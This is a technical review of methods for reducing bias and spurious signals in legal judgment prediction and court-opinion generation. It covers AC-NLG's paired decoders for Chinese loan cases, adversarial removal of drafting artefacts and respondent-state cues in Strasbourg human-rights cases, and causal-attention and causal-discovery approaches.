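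Word overlap doesn't reliably measure whether an opinion reaches the right decision, since "the court supports the claim" and "the court does not support the claim" are almost identical. Wu and colleagues therefore had five people with legal training rate the drafts for 500 test cases, half of which had supported claims. On a scale from 1 (totally wrong) to 5 (totally correct), the rulings in the baseline's drafts averaged 3.34 when the claim was supported and 1.78 when it was not. AC-NLG's averaged 3.52 and 3.24, reducing the gap between the two groups from 1.56 to 0.28 points. Ratings for the reasons and for fluency rose only slightly.

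This is good evidence that the complete system writes better opinions than the baseline when a claim should fail. But the annotators did not rate the version with a single decoder, so the ratings don't show how much of the improvement comes from the paired decoders and how much from the claim-aware encoder.

### Where the improvement came from

The adjusted formula weights the two rulings by P(j), which Wu and colleagues say their predictor approximates. But the predictor takes the claims and the facts as input, so it estimates P(j | I), the weight in the ordinary formula.

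This departure from the theory is fortunate, because a predictor that really used P(j) would always choose the supportive draft, which is the failure Wu and colleagues set out to prevent. Suppose the text of a case makes full support only 10% likely. The ordinary formula gives the supportive opinion a weight of 0.10, but the adjusted formula gives it 0.76, as it does in every other case, and that is above the 0.5 threshold.

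The graph also raises a problem with adjusting for the ruling. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) states that, for a valid backdoor adjustment, the variables adjusted for must block every path that enters the cause through an arrow pointing into it, and none of them may be an effect of the cause. A court's ruling on a loan normally fails the second condition because it is an effect of the claims and the facts. It is a step between the case and the opinion, not a common cause of both. Wu and colleagues avoid this in the graph by using the whole dataset, D(J), as the confounder, but their formula then sums over the ruling, j, in the individual case. Courts may word the facts with the ruling in mind, so that j does influence I, but the influence would then run in both directions and the simple formula would still not apply.

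A surplus of supported cases does not necessarily distort P(V | I). If lenders with weak evidence seldom sue, the dataset will give the model too few weak cases, but the rulings in those cases will still reflect how courts treat weak evidence. The rulings can become misleading, however, if lenders decide whether to sue based on information that the text leaves out. For instance, lenders who know that their receipts are forged may not sue, which would make receipts look more reliable in the data than they are in general.

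Joint training is a simpler explanation for the better predictions. The classifier without decoders learns from one yes-or-no label per case. In the full model, the same encoder is also trained to help generate the court's actual opinion, which gives reasons for the ruling, such as the lender's failure to prove an agreement on interest. This gives the encoder much more information about which facts matter. If joint training explains the improvement, a model with one ordinary decoder and a predictor might do just as well. Wu and colleagues did not report that experiment, and their single-decoder version has no predictor, so it has no score for predicting the ruling.

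The classifier was also a weak baseline. If 76% of the test cases were supported, as Wu and colleagues state, the recall figures imply that it was right about 72% of the time, less often than if it had always answered "supported". The full model was right about 90% of the time.

Even this comparison is uncertain, because the published scores do not fit a single test set. The share of supported cases, calculated from precision and recall, is about 64% for the classifier and about 80% for the other three models. At 64%, the classifier would be right about 68% of the time, slightly better than always answering "supported". Recall does not depend on the mix of outcomes, so the increase in recall on unsupported cases, from 44.3% to 72.9%, is more reliable than the increase in F1. Recall could still differ if the classifier was tested on easier or harder cases.

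On a test set of about 6,690 cases with the stated mix, AC-NLG's predictor would wrongly choose the supportive draft about 430 times and the unsupportive draft about 210 times, so most of its errors would still favour the lender.

AC-NLG can choose the right draft and still get the decision wrong. In another of the published examples, the plaintiff demanded $28,000 plus interest, and the facts record two loans of $10,000 each. The court awarded $20,000 and part of the interest, while the pointer-generator network awarded the full $28,000. AC-NLG's predictor correctly chose the unsupported draft, but that draft mentions only one loan, awards $10,000 and refuses all interest. In a third example, the court held a guarantor liable for a $20,000 loan. The predictor correctly chose the supported draft, but that draft supported the claim only against the borrower and left out the guarantor.

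The facts also come from finished judgments, and some of them nearly give away the result. In the example with the missing guarantor, the facts section includes the court's finding that the evidence was "legal, true and relevant" and its agreement with the plaintiff's account. A judge who wanted a draft before deciding the case would not have this text yet.

"De-biased" has a narrow meaning here. A model that recognises weak claims perfectly could still reproduce a court's prejudice against some borrowers. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the drafts treat men and women differently, or locals and migrants. They acknowledge that the training data may contain gender and racial bias, and suggest replacing words such as "he" and "she" with neutral ones in future work.

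### Later systems for drafting opinions

Larger pretrained models soon outperformed the paired decoders. *Enhancing Court View Generation with Knowledge Injection and Guidance* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the AC-NLG paper, retested AC-NLG on 41,693 cases from the same dataset, after removing very short and very long texts. AC-NLG had a ROUGE-L of 60.0. GPT-2, a small language model pretrained on general text and fine-tuned on the loan cases, reached 68.5 with no causal correction.

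Their own method reached 71.1. It still focuses on the plaintiff's claims but replaces the two decoders with one language model, GPT-2. A small added network supplies GPT-2 with legal keywords for four types of claim: principal, interest, debts shared by spouses, and guarantees. As GPT-2 generates text, a classifier reranks the ten most likely next words to favour text that addresses the case's claims.

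Li and colleagues also measured how well each draft covers the types of claim that the plaintiff raised. Their system had a macro-F1 of 87.8, compared with 75.9 for GPT-2 and 66.0 for AC-NLG. But a draft can get full marks for discussing a guarantee even if it wrongly holds the guarantor liable. In the $495,000 case, the measure would detect that the baseline omitted C, but it would not detect an incorrect ruling against C. It therefore does not test whether the paired decoders did what they were designed to do.

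The same experiment gives another reason to distrust word overlap. GPT-3.5, which had no training on the loan cases, scored only 32.5 on ROUGE-L. Yet ten annotators with legal backgrounds rated its drafts 3.82 out of 5 for how well they fit the claims, compared with 2.52 for AC-NLG's. A two-point difference in ROUGE-L, like the one between AC-NLG and its baseline, is therefore weak evidence of a difference in the quality of the opinions.

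Much of the later work concerns criminal cases, which have charges instead of a plaintiff's claims. *Unleashing the Power of LLMs in Court View Generation* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which also shares several authors with the earlier work, divides the opinion into the charge, the law articles and the prison term. Its system prompts a language model separately for the charge and the articles, giving it similar past cases and legal reference material. For the prison term, the model extracts details such as the quantity of drugs, and a short program calculates the sentence from official guidelines. On one dataset, the predicted term was within 25% of the real one in 49% of cases, compared with 42% for the best conventionally trained model. Like AC-NLG, the system separates the decision from the wording, but it makes no causal correction.

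*Event Grounded Criminal Court View Generation with Cooperative (Large) Language Models* (2024) describes a system that extracts the main events from the facts and uses them to guide the opinion. Hou and Zeng (2025), in *ShiZhi*, trained a small language model on more than 110,000 criminal cases. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Lightweight Large Language Models for Court View Generation*, compared several models with fewer than two billion parameters. They mention AC-NLG as earlier work on interpretability and fairness, but train their own models only to predict the next word of the real opinion. They score the results by word overlap and by whether the draft names the correct charge, neither of which measures whether a model favours one side.

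Backdoor adjustment is also technically difficult to use with large language models. The method needs the confounder to be observed, and *Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Planning with Commonsense Prompting* (2022) points out that the models' pretraining data usually is not. A developer can count the supported claims in the loan cases used for fine-tuning, but not in all the legal text used for pretraining. The developer could still produce paired drafts by prompting a model to write an opinion for each outcome, and then choose between them.

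Newer benchmarks place more weight on the decision itself. *JuDGE* (Su, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write an entire judgment from the facts. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), which also shares authors with AC-NLG, gave nine language models 3,462 cases and asked for the court's reasons and orders. In the 1,650 civil cases, it classified the outcome of each draft as upheld, partially upheld or rejected. Macro-F1 ranged from 0.63 for WisdomInterrogatory, a Chinese legal model, to 0.83 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

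A model that always sided with the plaintiff could score at most 0.33 on this measure. Hu and colleagues thus account for the less common outcomes, as AC-NLG does, but through the scoring rather than by changing the models. They do not report separate scores for the three outcomes, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors favour plaintiffs. They also score the sums that each party must pay, which would catch an error like the missing $10,000 loan. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.76 on these sums, where 1 means an exact match.

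Wu and colleagues listed more accurate rulings on individual claims as a goal for future work. *LexPilot* (2026), a benchmark for legal advice to laypeople, tests models on such rulings. The model reads a plaintiff's conversation with an adviser and predicts whether the court will support, partially support or dismiss each claim. In the $495,000 case, it would make one prediction for the claim against B and another for the claim against C.

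*Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns the roles of judge, plaintiff and defendant to separate language-model agents. The agents present evidence and debate, and the judge then writes one opinion. Like AC-NLG with its paired drafts, the system develops a case for each side, but its judge decides after the debate, while AC-NLG's predictor does not take the drafts as input.

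Chen and colleagues tested the simulation on 100 civil cases, with three models taking turns as the judge. They used one of these models, Kimi-K2.5, to score all the results, including its own, against the real judgments. Overall scores were 2% to 7% higher than when the same judge model wrote directly from the facts. Scores for identifying who is liable, the point on which the claim against C depended, rose by 7% to 9%. Agreement with the court's decision rose by 6% for two models and fell by 1% for the third.

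## Removing drafting artefacts and country signals from European human rights cases

The system for loan disputes was meant to correct an imbalance in the outcomes of whole cases. Strasbourg judgments also contain more specific signals, such as a stock phrase or the name of the accused state. Santosh and colleagues worked with a human rights lawyer to find these signals and trained models to ignore them. They then measured accuracy and checked whether the models relied more on the passages lawyers consider relevant.

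### Two datasets and four tasks

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) introduced a dataset of about 11,500 cases. Each case is labelled with the Convention articles that the state violated, if any, and an importance score. The court found a violation in half of the 7,100 training cases, which date from 2013 or earlier, and in 66% of the 2,998 test cases, which date from 2014 to 2018.

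*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second dataset of about 11,000 cases. The dataset also lists the articles the applicant accused the state of violating. Santosh and colleagues used a version limited to ten articles, with 9,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases.

They trained models on four tasks:

- **Binary violation** (2019 dataset): did the court find any violation?
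- **Allegations** (2021 dataset): which articles did the applicant invoke?
- **Article violation** (2021 dataset): which articles did the court find the state had violated?
- **Violation given the allegations** (2021 dataset): the same question, but the model also receives the list of articles that the applicant invoked.

The last task is the most realistic, because judges know what the applicant alleges.

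### Paragraph numbers and the word "represented"

In the 2019 dataset, 2,608 of the 7,100 training cases were inadmissible complaints, which count as "no violation" although the court had not ruled on their merits.

The court drafts admissible and inadmissible cases differently. The facts section of an inadmissible case nearly always starts with a stock sentence that gives the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In an admissible case, this information is in an earlier procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. Paragraph numbering begins in that earlier section, so the facts start at a higher number.

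| Training cases | Violation | "No violation" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 3,551 | 3,549 |
| Inadmissible | 0 | 2,608 |
| Average first paragraph number | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Contain the word "represented" | 17% | 68% |
| Average number of sentences | 55 | 35 |

Trained models changed their prediction when Santosh and colleagues inserted the word "represented" into the facts of a case that had ended in a finding of a violation. The researchers do not report how often this happened.

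Santosh and colleagues also deleted the paragraph numbers from the test texts. The macro-F1 of their baseline, a hierarchical LegalBERT model, fell from 81.23 to 51.16 (out of 100), barely better than the 49.1 that Chalkidis and colleagues measured in 2019 for a coin toss. But the model scored 82.67 after retraining on texts that also lacked the numbers.

The drop to 51.16 shows that the original model relied heavily on the numbers, though it may exaggerate how heavily, because the model was trained only on texts that contained them. The recovery to 82.67 shows that a model can score well without the numbers. The retrained model may still not be using legally relevant facts, since the stock sentence and the difference in length remained in the texts.

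Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, later rechecked the labels and found that only 652 of the 3,549 "no violation" training cases were true non-violations. Most of the others were inadmissible, and in some the court had found a violation that the keyword search used for labelling had missed. In the test set, 382 of the 1,024 "no violation" cases were true non-violations and 631 were wholly inadmissible.

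By these figures, a rule that identified the 631 inadmissible cases and labelled all the others "violation" would have a macro-F1 of about 83.6. That is higher than any model in either paper, even though the rule does not distinguish violations from lawful acts by the state. The 2021 dataset has far fewer of these errors, with 726 of its 762 "no violation" training cases labelled correctly.

Namazov and colleagues built a new dataset without inadmissible cases, with 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations. On a balanced subset, LegalBERT reached an F1 of 0.77, compared with about 0.5 for guessing, so the facts sections contain useful information beyond admissibility. Some of that information could still be spurious, because the researchers kept the mix of articles and dates similar in the two groups but did not control for text length or the respondent state (the state accused of the violation).

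Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal to compare deleting phrases at test time with retraining without them. They used a language model to pick out 200 three-word phrases that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". Deleting these phrases from the test texts lowered macro-F1 from 62.27 to 60.85, and retraining without them raised it to 61.62. A model given only the 200 phrases scored 56.07, compared with about 51 for legal experts who read the same case summaries as the other models.

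The drop was probably much smaller than in the Strasbourg cases because the input was a short summary written by a language model that was told to leave out the outcome. The list of phrases was also rough. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 agreed with the language model on only 53% of them. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", seems to describe a type of claim rather than its result.

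### Training a model to ignore the signals

Paragraph numbers are easy to delete, but other signals are harder to find, and some, such as text length, are not words, so they cannot simply be deleted. Santosh and colleagues therefore used a two-step method.

To find suspicious words, the researchers first trained small decision trees, which predict the outcome from at most three yes-or-no questions about the words in a text. They noted the words a tree used, removed them from the texts and trained another tree, repeating this several times. A statistical filter excluded very rare words. The first trees used only a few words but came close to the accuracy of the BERT models on some tasks.

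The lawyer, one of the paper's authors, then decided which words were legally irrelevant. For binary violation, her list was "represented", "national", "mr", "summarised", "practising", "lawyer", "agent" and "paragraph". Most of these come from the stock sentence. Reviewing words took much less work than marking the relevant passages in thousands of cases.

The lists for the other tasks are more debatable. The lawyer kept a word only if it could be part of legal reasoning on its own. She rejected "religious", for example, because the legal concept is freedom of religion and several articles can involve religion. But the list for article violation also includes "arrested" and "detained", which are useful clues that a case concerns the right to liberty.

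The second step is adversarial training. The model has a feature extractor F, which converts the case text x into a list of numbers F(x), and a classifier C, which uses those numbers to predict the outcome y. Santosh and colleagues added a discriminator Dₖ for each unwanted signal k. One discriminator tries to guess the respondent state from F(x), another the length of the text, and another which of the listed words it contains. The correct answer for each signal is yₖ. Training pursues two goals:

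- Each discriminator Dₖ minimises L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ).
- The extractor F and the classifier C minimise L(C(F(x)), y) − Σₖ λₖ L(Dₖ(F(x)), yₖ).

L is the loss, which is larger for worse predictions. The first goal trains the discriminators to detect the signals as well as possible. In the second, the term L(C(F(x)), y) rewards correct predictions of the outcome, and the minus sign before the sum rewards the extractor when the discriminators do badly. The weight λₖ determines how much accuracy can be lost to hide signal k.

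A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminators makes it possible to pursue both goals at once. When the model makes a prediction, the layer passes F(x) on unchanged. When the model learns from its errors, it multiplies the correction sent back to the extractor by a negative number.

Suppose one of the numbers in F(x) tends to be high in cases against Russia. The discriminator learns to predict "Russia" when the number is high. Without the layer, training would adjust the extractor to make the number a better clue, because that would reduce the discriminator's error. The layer reverses this adjustment, so the clue gets weaker.

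If this worked perfectly, F(x) would have the same distribution for every state. In tasks where F(x) is the classifier's only input, the predictions would then satisfy demographic parity, even if some states violate the Convention more often than others.

Santosh and colleagues did not report whether a newly trained classifier could still recover the state, length or words from F(x). A small loss of accuracy could therefore be partly due to incomplete removal of these signals, as on the law-school data.

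### Effect on accuracy

The article tasks use two further metrics. Micro-F1 pools the predictions for all articles before calculating F1, so it gives more weight to common articles such as Article 6, the right to a fair trial, which applicants invoked in 60% of the training cases. Hard macro-F1 averages F1 over the articles, but counts a case as a negative example for an article only if the applicant invoked that article and the court found no violation. This prevents a model from scoring well just by recognising that a case about a trial is unrelated to freedom of assembly.

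| Signals removed | Binary violation (macro-F1) | Allegations (micro-F1) | Article violation (micro-F1) | Article violation (hard macro-F1) | Violation given allegations (micro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 81.23 | 78.08 | 69.28 | 55.30 | 77.42 |
| Paragraph numbers | 82.67 | 77.82 | 68.94 | 55.62 | 77.20 |
| Numbers and state | 81.22 | 76.31 | 67.47 | 54.04 | 76.83 |
| Numbers and length | 81.99 | 78.06 | 69.18 | 56.10 | 79.07 |
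| Numbers and words | 82.00 | 77.68 | 69.06 | 55.71 | 78.87 |
| All of these | 81.53 | 77.46 | 68.32 | 53.74 | 78.71 |

Compared with the baseline, removing all the signals raised the score by 0.3 points for binary violation and 1.3 points for violation given the allegations. It lowered micro-F1 for article violation by 1.0 point and hard macro-F1 by 1.6 points.

Deleting paragraph numbers raised the score for binary violation by 1.4 points, but adversarial training then lowered it by 1.1, so the overall gain was small. Removing "arrested", "detained" and the other listed words did not lower the scores for article violation, perhaps because other words carry the same information.

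Most of these differences are too small to interpret with confidence. Santosh and colleagues report one score per model and do not show how much scores vary between training runs. When Chalkidis and colleagues trained a similar hierarchical BERT five times on the 2019 dataset, its macro-F1 had a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The results are good evidence that debiasing did not cause a large drop in accuracy, but weak evidence that it improved accuracy.

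The test cases also come from the same court as the training cases and contain the same artefacts, so the baseline could still benefit from those artefacts. The retrained model did more than 31 points better than the baseline on texts without paragraph numbers, where the baseline did not have this advantage.

A model may not need to understand the facts to score 77 or 79 at predicting violations given the allegations. In the training data, the court found a violation in 85% of the cases where the applicant invoked Article 6, and in 31% of those involving Article 14, which prohibits discrimination. Predicting a violation of every article the applicant invoked would give a micro-F1 of about 87 on the training cases, though this rule could score lower on the later test cases.

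### Agreement with lawyers

Santosh and colleagues mainly wanted models to rely on the paragraphs that lawyers consider relevant. They measured this with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. It adds up the model's sensitivity to the word as the input changes gradually from blank to the full text. They combined the word scores into a score for each paragraph. If the lawyer had marked 12 paragraphs in a case as relevant, they took the model's 12 highest-scoring paragraphs and calculated what percentage of them the lawyer had marked.

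| | Binary violation, validation cases | Binary violation, test cases | Allegations | Article violation | Violation given allegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.67 | 28.22 | 36.65 | 36.65 | 36.65 |
| Baseline | 39.04 | 29.73 | 39.07 | 40.10 | 41.36 |
| Paragraph numbers removed | 41.81 | 31.53 | 41.47 | 41.93 | 41.86 |
| All signals removed | 44.42 | 34.48 | 44.84 | 45.95 | 44.91 |
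| p-value (last two models) | 0.164 | 0.013 | 0.031 | 0.008 | 0.071 |

Agreement rose in every column but remained below 50%. For article violation, it rose from 40.10% to 41.93% without paragraph numbers and to 45.95% without any of the signals. A random choice would give 36.65%.

The samples were small, with 25 cases for each of the two binary violation columns and the same 50 cases for the other three. The p-values compare the last two models, not the final model with the baseline. Three of the five are below 0.05, but a standard correction for five comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.01, and only the p-value for article violation would be below that.

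The lawyer who chose the irrelevant words also marked the paragraphs for binary violation, so her views shaped both the method and the test. A different expert marked the other 50 cases for the 2021 dataset, so they are a more independent check. But that expert was looking for paragraphs that supported the allegations, and Santosh and colleagues assumed that the same paragraphs were relevant to whether the court found a violation.

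Training a model to select paragraphs may work better than removing distractions. In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues trained models to choose about 30% of a case's paragraphs and predict the allegations from those alone. The best version included a penalty for selections not clearly better than random ones. On the same 50 cases, 53.6% of its top-ranked paragraphs matched the expert's, compared with 44.84% for the debiased model on the allegations task. The comparison is rough because the two papers obtained the rankings in different ways. The paragraph-selecting models still sometimes treated a medical examination as a sign of alleged torture when there was no concrete evidence for it.

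Experts also disagree about which words matter. In *From Dissonance to Insights* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2023), two specialists in human rights law marked the relevant words in 40 cases, separately for each article the applicant had invoked. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.24, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed less on Article 6, which covers many different complaints about trials, and on allegations missing from the court's database. A model that disagrees with one lawyer is therefore not necessarily wrong.

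Agreement between the models and the two specialists was even lower, with a kappa of 0.09 to 0.12. Giving the models the text of the relevant Convention article raised micro-F1 from about 66 to about 74 but barely changed their agreement with the specialists.

Integrated gradients may not reliably identify what a model uses, either. Namazov and colleagues removed the words that this method ranked as important and measured how much LegalBERT's confidence fell. The normalised score was 0.43, no better than the 0.45 for random words. Better agreement with a lawyer could therefore reflect a change in the explanations more than a change in what the model relies on.

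Newer language models can write out their reasons, which makes them easier to judge. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 predict the outcomes of 22 freedom-of-expression cases. Its accuracy was 77% or 82%, depending on the prompt, a difference of one case. Always answering "violation" would have given 77%. The prompt with instructions from a legal expert raised law students' ratings of the analysis from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but it gave the lower accuracy. Across all the rated answers, the quality of the analysis barely correlated with whether the prediction was correct (r = 0.08).

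### Removing names

Three years before the work on paragraph numbers, Chalkidis and colleagues tested whether models used the names of people and places in the 2019 dataset. An attention map from one model had highlighted "Kharkiv" and the city's police station in a case about police violence, which made them suspect bias. They used software to replace every name it recognised with a general tag, such as "LOCATION", then retrained and retested the models.

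| Model | Original text (macro-F1) | Names replaced (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| Recurrent network | 79.5 | 78.9 |
| Hierarchical recurrent network | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| Hierarchical BERT | 82.0 | 80.1 |

Only hierarchical BERT lost more than one point. Chalkidis and colleagues suggest that it relied more on names because training could adjust its word representations, while those in the two recurrent networks were fixed.

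The results measure how well models can do without names, not how much the original models used them. As with the paragraph numbers, a model that relied on names could learn to use something else after retraining. Chalkidis and colleagues did not report replacing the names only in the test texts. The dataset also still contained the inadmissible cases, whose low paragraph numbers and stock sentence gave the models other easy ways to predict the outcome.

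Even after the software replaces names, words such as "he" and "she" still reveal gender, and the description of a legal system may reveal the country. The software may also have removed useful facts such as dates, which help determine whether a trial took too long.

### Whether the respondent state is irrelevant

Of the three signals targeted by adversarial training, the respondent state caused the largest drop in micro-F1 when removed. The score fell by 1.5 points for both allegations and article violation, compared with the model where only paragraph numbers had been removed. When the model received the list of allegations, the drop was only 0.4 points.

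This suggests that the state mainly helped the models predict which articles were at issue. Applicants bring certain complaints more often against certain governments, so the state is a clue to the subject of a case. The court already has this information because the application lists the complaints. Most of the measured drop in accuracy may therefore come from the artificial requirement that models infer the complaints, although differences this small could also be due to chance.

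Ignoring which state is involved is a sound principle for deciding cases, but Santosh and colleagues mention that some patterns of facts, such as prison overcrowding, are specific to particular states.

Suppose the court has repeatedly found that prisons in one state are overcrowded, and a new applicant complains about a prison there. If the facts section gives the size of the cell and the number of prisoners, a model can use those facts and ignore the state. If the section is brief, the state may be the only sign of overcrowding, and removing it would make the model less accurate. The state would then be a proxy for a legally relevant fact, like the police district in the made-up criminal cases, and the better remedy would again be to add the missing information, here the court's earlier findings about that prison system.

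Adversarial training doesn't separate such a proxy from a spurious signal, because it penalises any information in F(x) that helps identify the state, including details of a prison system that are relevant to the complaint. The same problem affects fairness tests that treat the state as a sensitive attribute, as *HALF* (2025) does by comparing Eastern European states with the rest of Europe.

The respondent state may also matter for one part of a judgment and not for another. After finding a violation, the court can award money for suffering and other harm that has no market price. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 14,575 cases for predicting these awards. They deliberately give the models the respondent state and figures about its economy, along with the facts and the articles violated. The court publishes no formula for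 the amounts, and they are hard to predict. The best model's average error was €9,881, compared with €11,006 for always predicting the median award from the training cases. If awards depend partly on each country's economic conditions, a model would need information about the state to predict the amount, even if it should ignore the state when predicting whether there was a violation.

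## Separating causes from correlates in Chinese legal text

Santosh and colleagues gave their models a list of signals to ignore. Other researchers try to tell a model which facts the decision depends on, usually through a causal graph with arrows from the facts to the outcome. Much of this work uses Chinese judgments. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make a general argument for the approach in *Rethinking the Development of Large Language Models from the Causal Perspective*, although they tested it on English texts.

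### Why test scores may not find the right model

Chen and colleagues divide the information in a case into C, which determines the judgment under the law, and N, which does not. If Bob, a 47-year-old white man, robs Alice of her car, the robbery belongs to C, while Bob's age and race belong to N, along with the text's punctuation and writing style. An earlier version of the paper, *Knowledge is Power* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), presents a causal graph in which a judge writes the text from both C and N, but only C affects the judgment, Y. C and N can still be correlated. For example, if male robbers cause more serious damage on average, a model may learn to predict longer sentences from gender instead of damage.

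The researchers list 11 patterns of links between C, N and Y that a model could learn while fitting the training data perfectly. Only one, the correct pattern, relies on C alone. Test cases usually come from the same source as the training cases, so models that learn the other ten patterns can also score well, and the highest score does not reliably identify the right model. The researchers argue that more varied training data would exclude only six of the ten wrong patterns, while a change to the model's architecture could exclude all ten.

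The assumption that N has no effect on the judgment comes from the rule of law, which requires every judge to apply the same rules. It describes how courts should decide cases, so the graph misrepresents the data if the recorded judgments contain label bias.

Chen and colleagues masked a single "[" in a Strasbourg case to show that existing models rely on N. LegalBERT's prediction changed from no violation to violations of six articles. They also ranked the words in each case by how much masking each one lowered the model's score for the correct answer. Given only the top 5% of words, LegalBERT kept 92% of its F1 score, and the most common words in this group were "the", "of" and punctuation marks.

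The second result is weaker than it looks. The ranking uses the correct answer, so the selected words are bound to favour it. The top words also had much the same frequencies as words in the training data generally, which one would expect from a random selection.

### Restricting attention

BERT updates each word's representation with information from the other words, in proportion to attention weights that it calculates for every pair. Chen and colleagues' method, CASAM (causality-aware self-attention mechanism), changes these weights.

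First, a standard language-processing tool extracts triples of subject, verb and object, such as "the first applicant", "had received" and "supplement". A second tool merges expressions that refer to the same person or thing. The result is a matrix A, with a 1 for each pair of words that the researchers treat as causal and a 0 for every other pair. The new attention scores are

S′ = αS + (1 − α) S ⊙ A,

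where S contains the original scores, ⊙ multiplies matching entries and α is between 0 and 1. Pairs marked 1 keep their score, and the scores of all other pairs are multiplied by α. If α is 0.5, for example, a score of 2 becomes 1. A softmax function then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1.

Multiplying their scores by α does not always reduce attention to the unmarked pairs. With α at 0.5, a score of −2 becomes −1, which increases the pair's weight. Even with α at 0, an unmarked pair still gets some weight, because only its score is zero. Chen and colleagues also say that α should be higher when the extraction tool is more accurate, but in their formula a higher α gives the tool less influence.

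More basically, the tool recognises grammar, not legal relevance, and neither a lawyer nor a causal discovery algorithm chose the links. The tool could mark "Mr Smith represented the applicant" as causal because it has a subject, a verb and an object, even though similar wording revealed which cases were inadmissible in the older Strasbourg dataset.

### Accuracy and robustness

Chen and colleagues tested CASAM on predicting the violated and alleged articles in the newer Strasbourg dataset and the clause types in LEDGAR, a set of 80,000 clauses from US contracts. They compared CASAM with eight baselines, including an SVM, BERT and LegalBERT, on which CASAM is built. The 2022 paper also tested a simpler method that mixes the original text with a version containing only the extracted triples.

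| Task and metric | LegalBERT | Filtered text | CASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated articles, micro-F1 | 72.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| Violated articles, macro-F1 | 66.0 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Alleged articles, micro-F1 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Alleged articles, macro-F1 | 75.2 | 76.7 | 76.0 |
| Contract clauses, micro-F1 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 88.7 |
| Contract clauses, macro-F1 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 83.5 |

CASAM did not reduce accuracy on these tests. For violated articles, the paper's text reports gains of 3.8% and 4.5%, but the scores rose by only 1.5 and 2.5 points. The paper gives one score per model and does not report how much scores vary between training runs.

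The researchers themselves argue that better scores on the same kind of data cannot show that a model has learned C. In the 2022 analysis, for example, filtering the text excludes only four of the ten wrong patterns and CASAM excludes all ten, yet their scores are almost the same.

The robustness tests are therefore more relevant. Legal experts helped design eight small changes that should rarely or never affect the judgment, such as masking a punctuation mark, an article or a preposition, or removing a sequence number. Chen and colleagues measured how often the prediction stayed the same, whether or not it was correct. On Strasbourg cases, LegalBERT already kept at least 99.5% of its predictions under every change, and CASAM kept at least 99.8%. Predictions changed most on contract clauses, where masking one word changed 11.3% of LegalBERT's and 10.3% of CASAM's. Some of those changes may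 be reasonable, since the type of a clause can depend on a single word such as "agriculture".

These tests could miss a signal that is spread through the text. Santosh and colleagues found a 30-point drop when they deleted all the paragraph numbers in their older dataset, and masking one token at a time might not reveal such an effect. None of the eight changes alters a person's gender, race or age, so we can learn little about discrimination from the results.

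The words that most affected CASAM's predictions provide more direct evidence. For violated articles, they included more meaningful words, such as "detention", than LegalBERT's did. For alleged articles, many were still function words and punctuation, which Chen and colleagues blame on errors by the extraction tool.

### Learning the arrows from criminal cases

*Everything Has a Cause* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) uses an algorithm to draw the causal graph. It covers five groups of easily confused charges from CAIL2018, such as fraud and extortion, or murder, intentional injury and involuntary manslaughter. The program extracts keywords for each charge and clusters similar ones into 20 to 60 factors, each either present or absent in a case.

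The algorithm, GFCI, then looks for factors that stop being related when other factors are held constant. Suppose "forge" and "fraud" are related overall, but not among cases that mention a lie or among those that don't. This suggests that no arrow directly connects "forge" and "fraud". But the same pattern fits forge → lie → fraud, fraud → lie → forge, and a graph in which the lie causes both. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and more data of this kind can't distinguish them. GFCI leaves the direction of these arrows undecided and also marks pairs that may share an unrecorded cause.

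Liu and colleagues added two rules. No arrow may run from a charge to a fact, and none may run from one factor to another that usually appears earlier in the text. They settled the remaining arrows at random, five times over, which gave five graphs. They then estimated the strength of each arrow from a factor T to a charge Y as

ψ = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)],

the change in the probability of the charge if someone could add the factor to a case. To estimate this, they matched each case containing the factor with a case that lacked it but had a similar estimated probability of containing it, given the other recorded factors.

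Matching gives the causal effect only if every confounder is recorded. GFCI allows for hidden causes when it draws the graph, but matching cannot correct for them. Intent, for example, can separate murder from involuntary manslaughter, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the facts section may not state it. Their program also ignores negation, so it can count an act as present when the text says the defendant did not commit it.

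The rule against arrows from charges to facts makes sense for events, but the factors are words in a finished judgment. In the paper's fraud example, the text says the defendant was "defrauding" the victim, and the graph has an arrow from "defraud" to "fraud". But a court that has decided to convict someone of fraud has a reason to choose that word, so the charge may have influenced the wording. The rule prevents the algorithm from discovering this.

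The graphs helped most when training data was scarce. Liu and colleagues used them in a simple classifier and to penalise a neural network when its attention to a word differed from that word's estimated causal strength. With 1% of the cases for training, average accuracy was 69.3% for the simple classifier, 59.9% for the ordinary network and 63.5% for the penalised one. With 50%, the figures were 84.5%, 83.4% and 85.4%.

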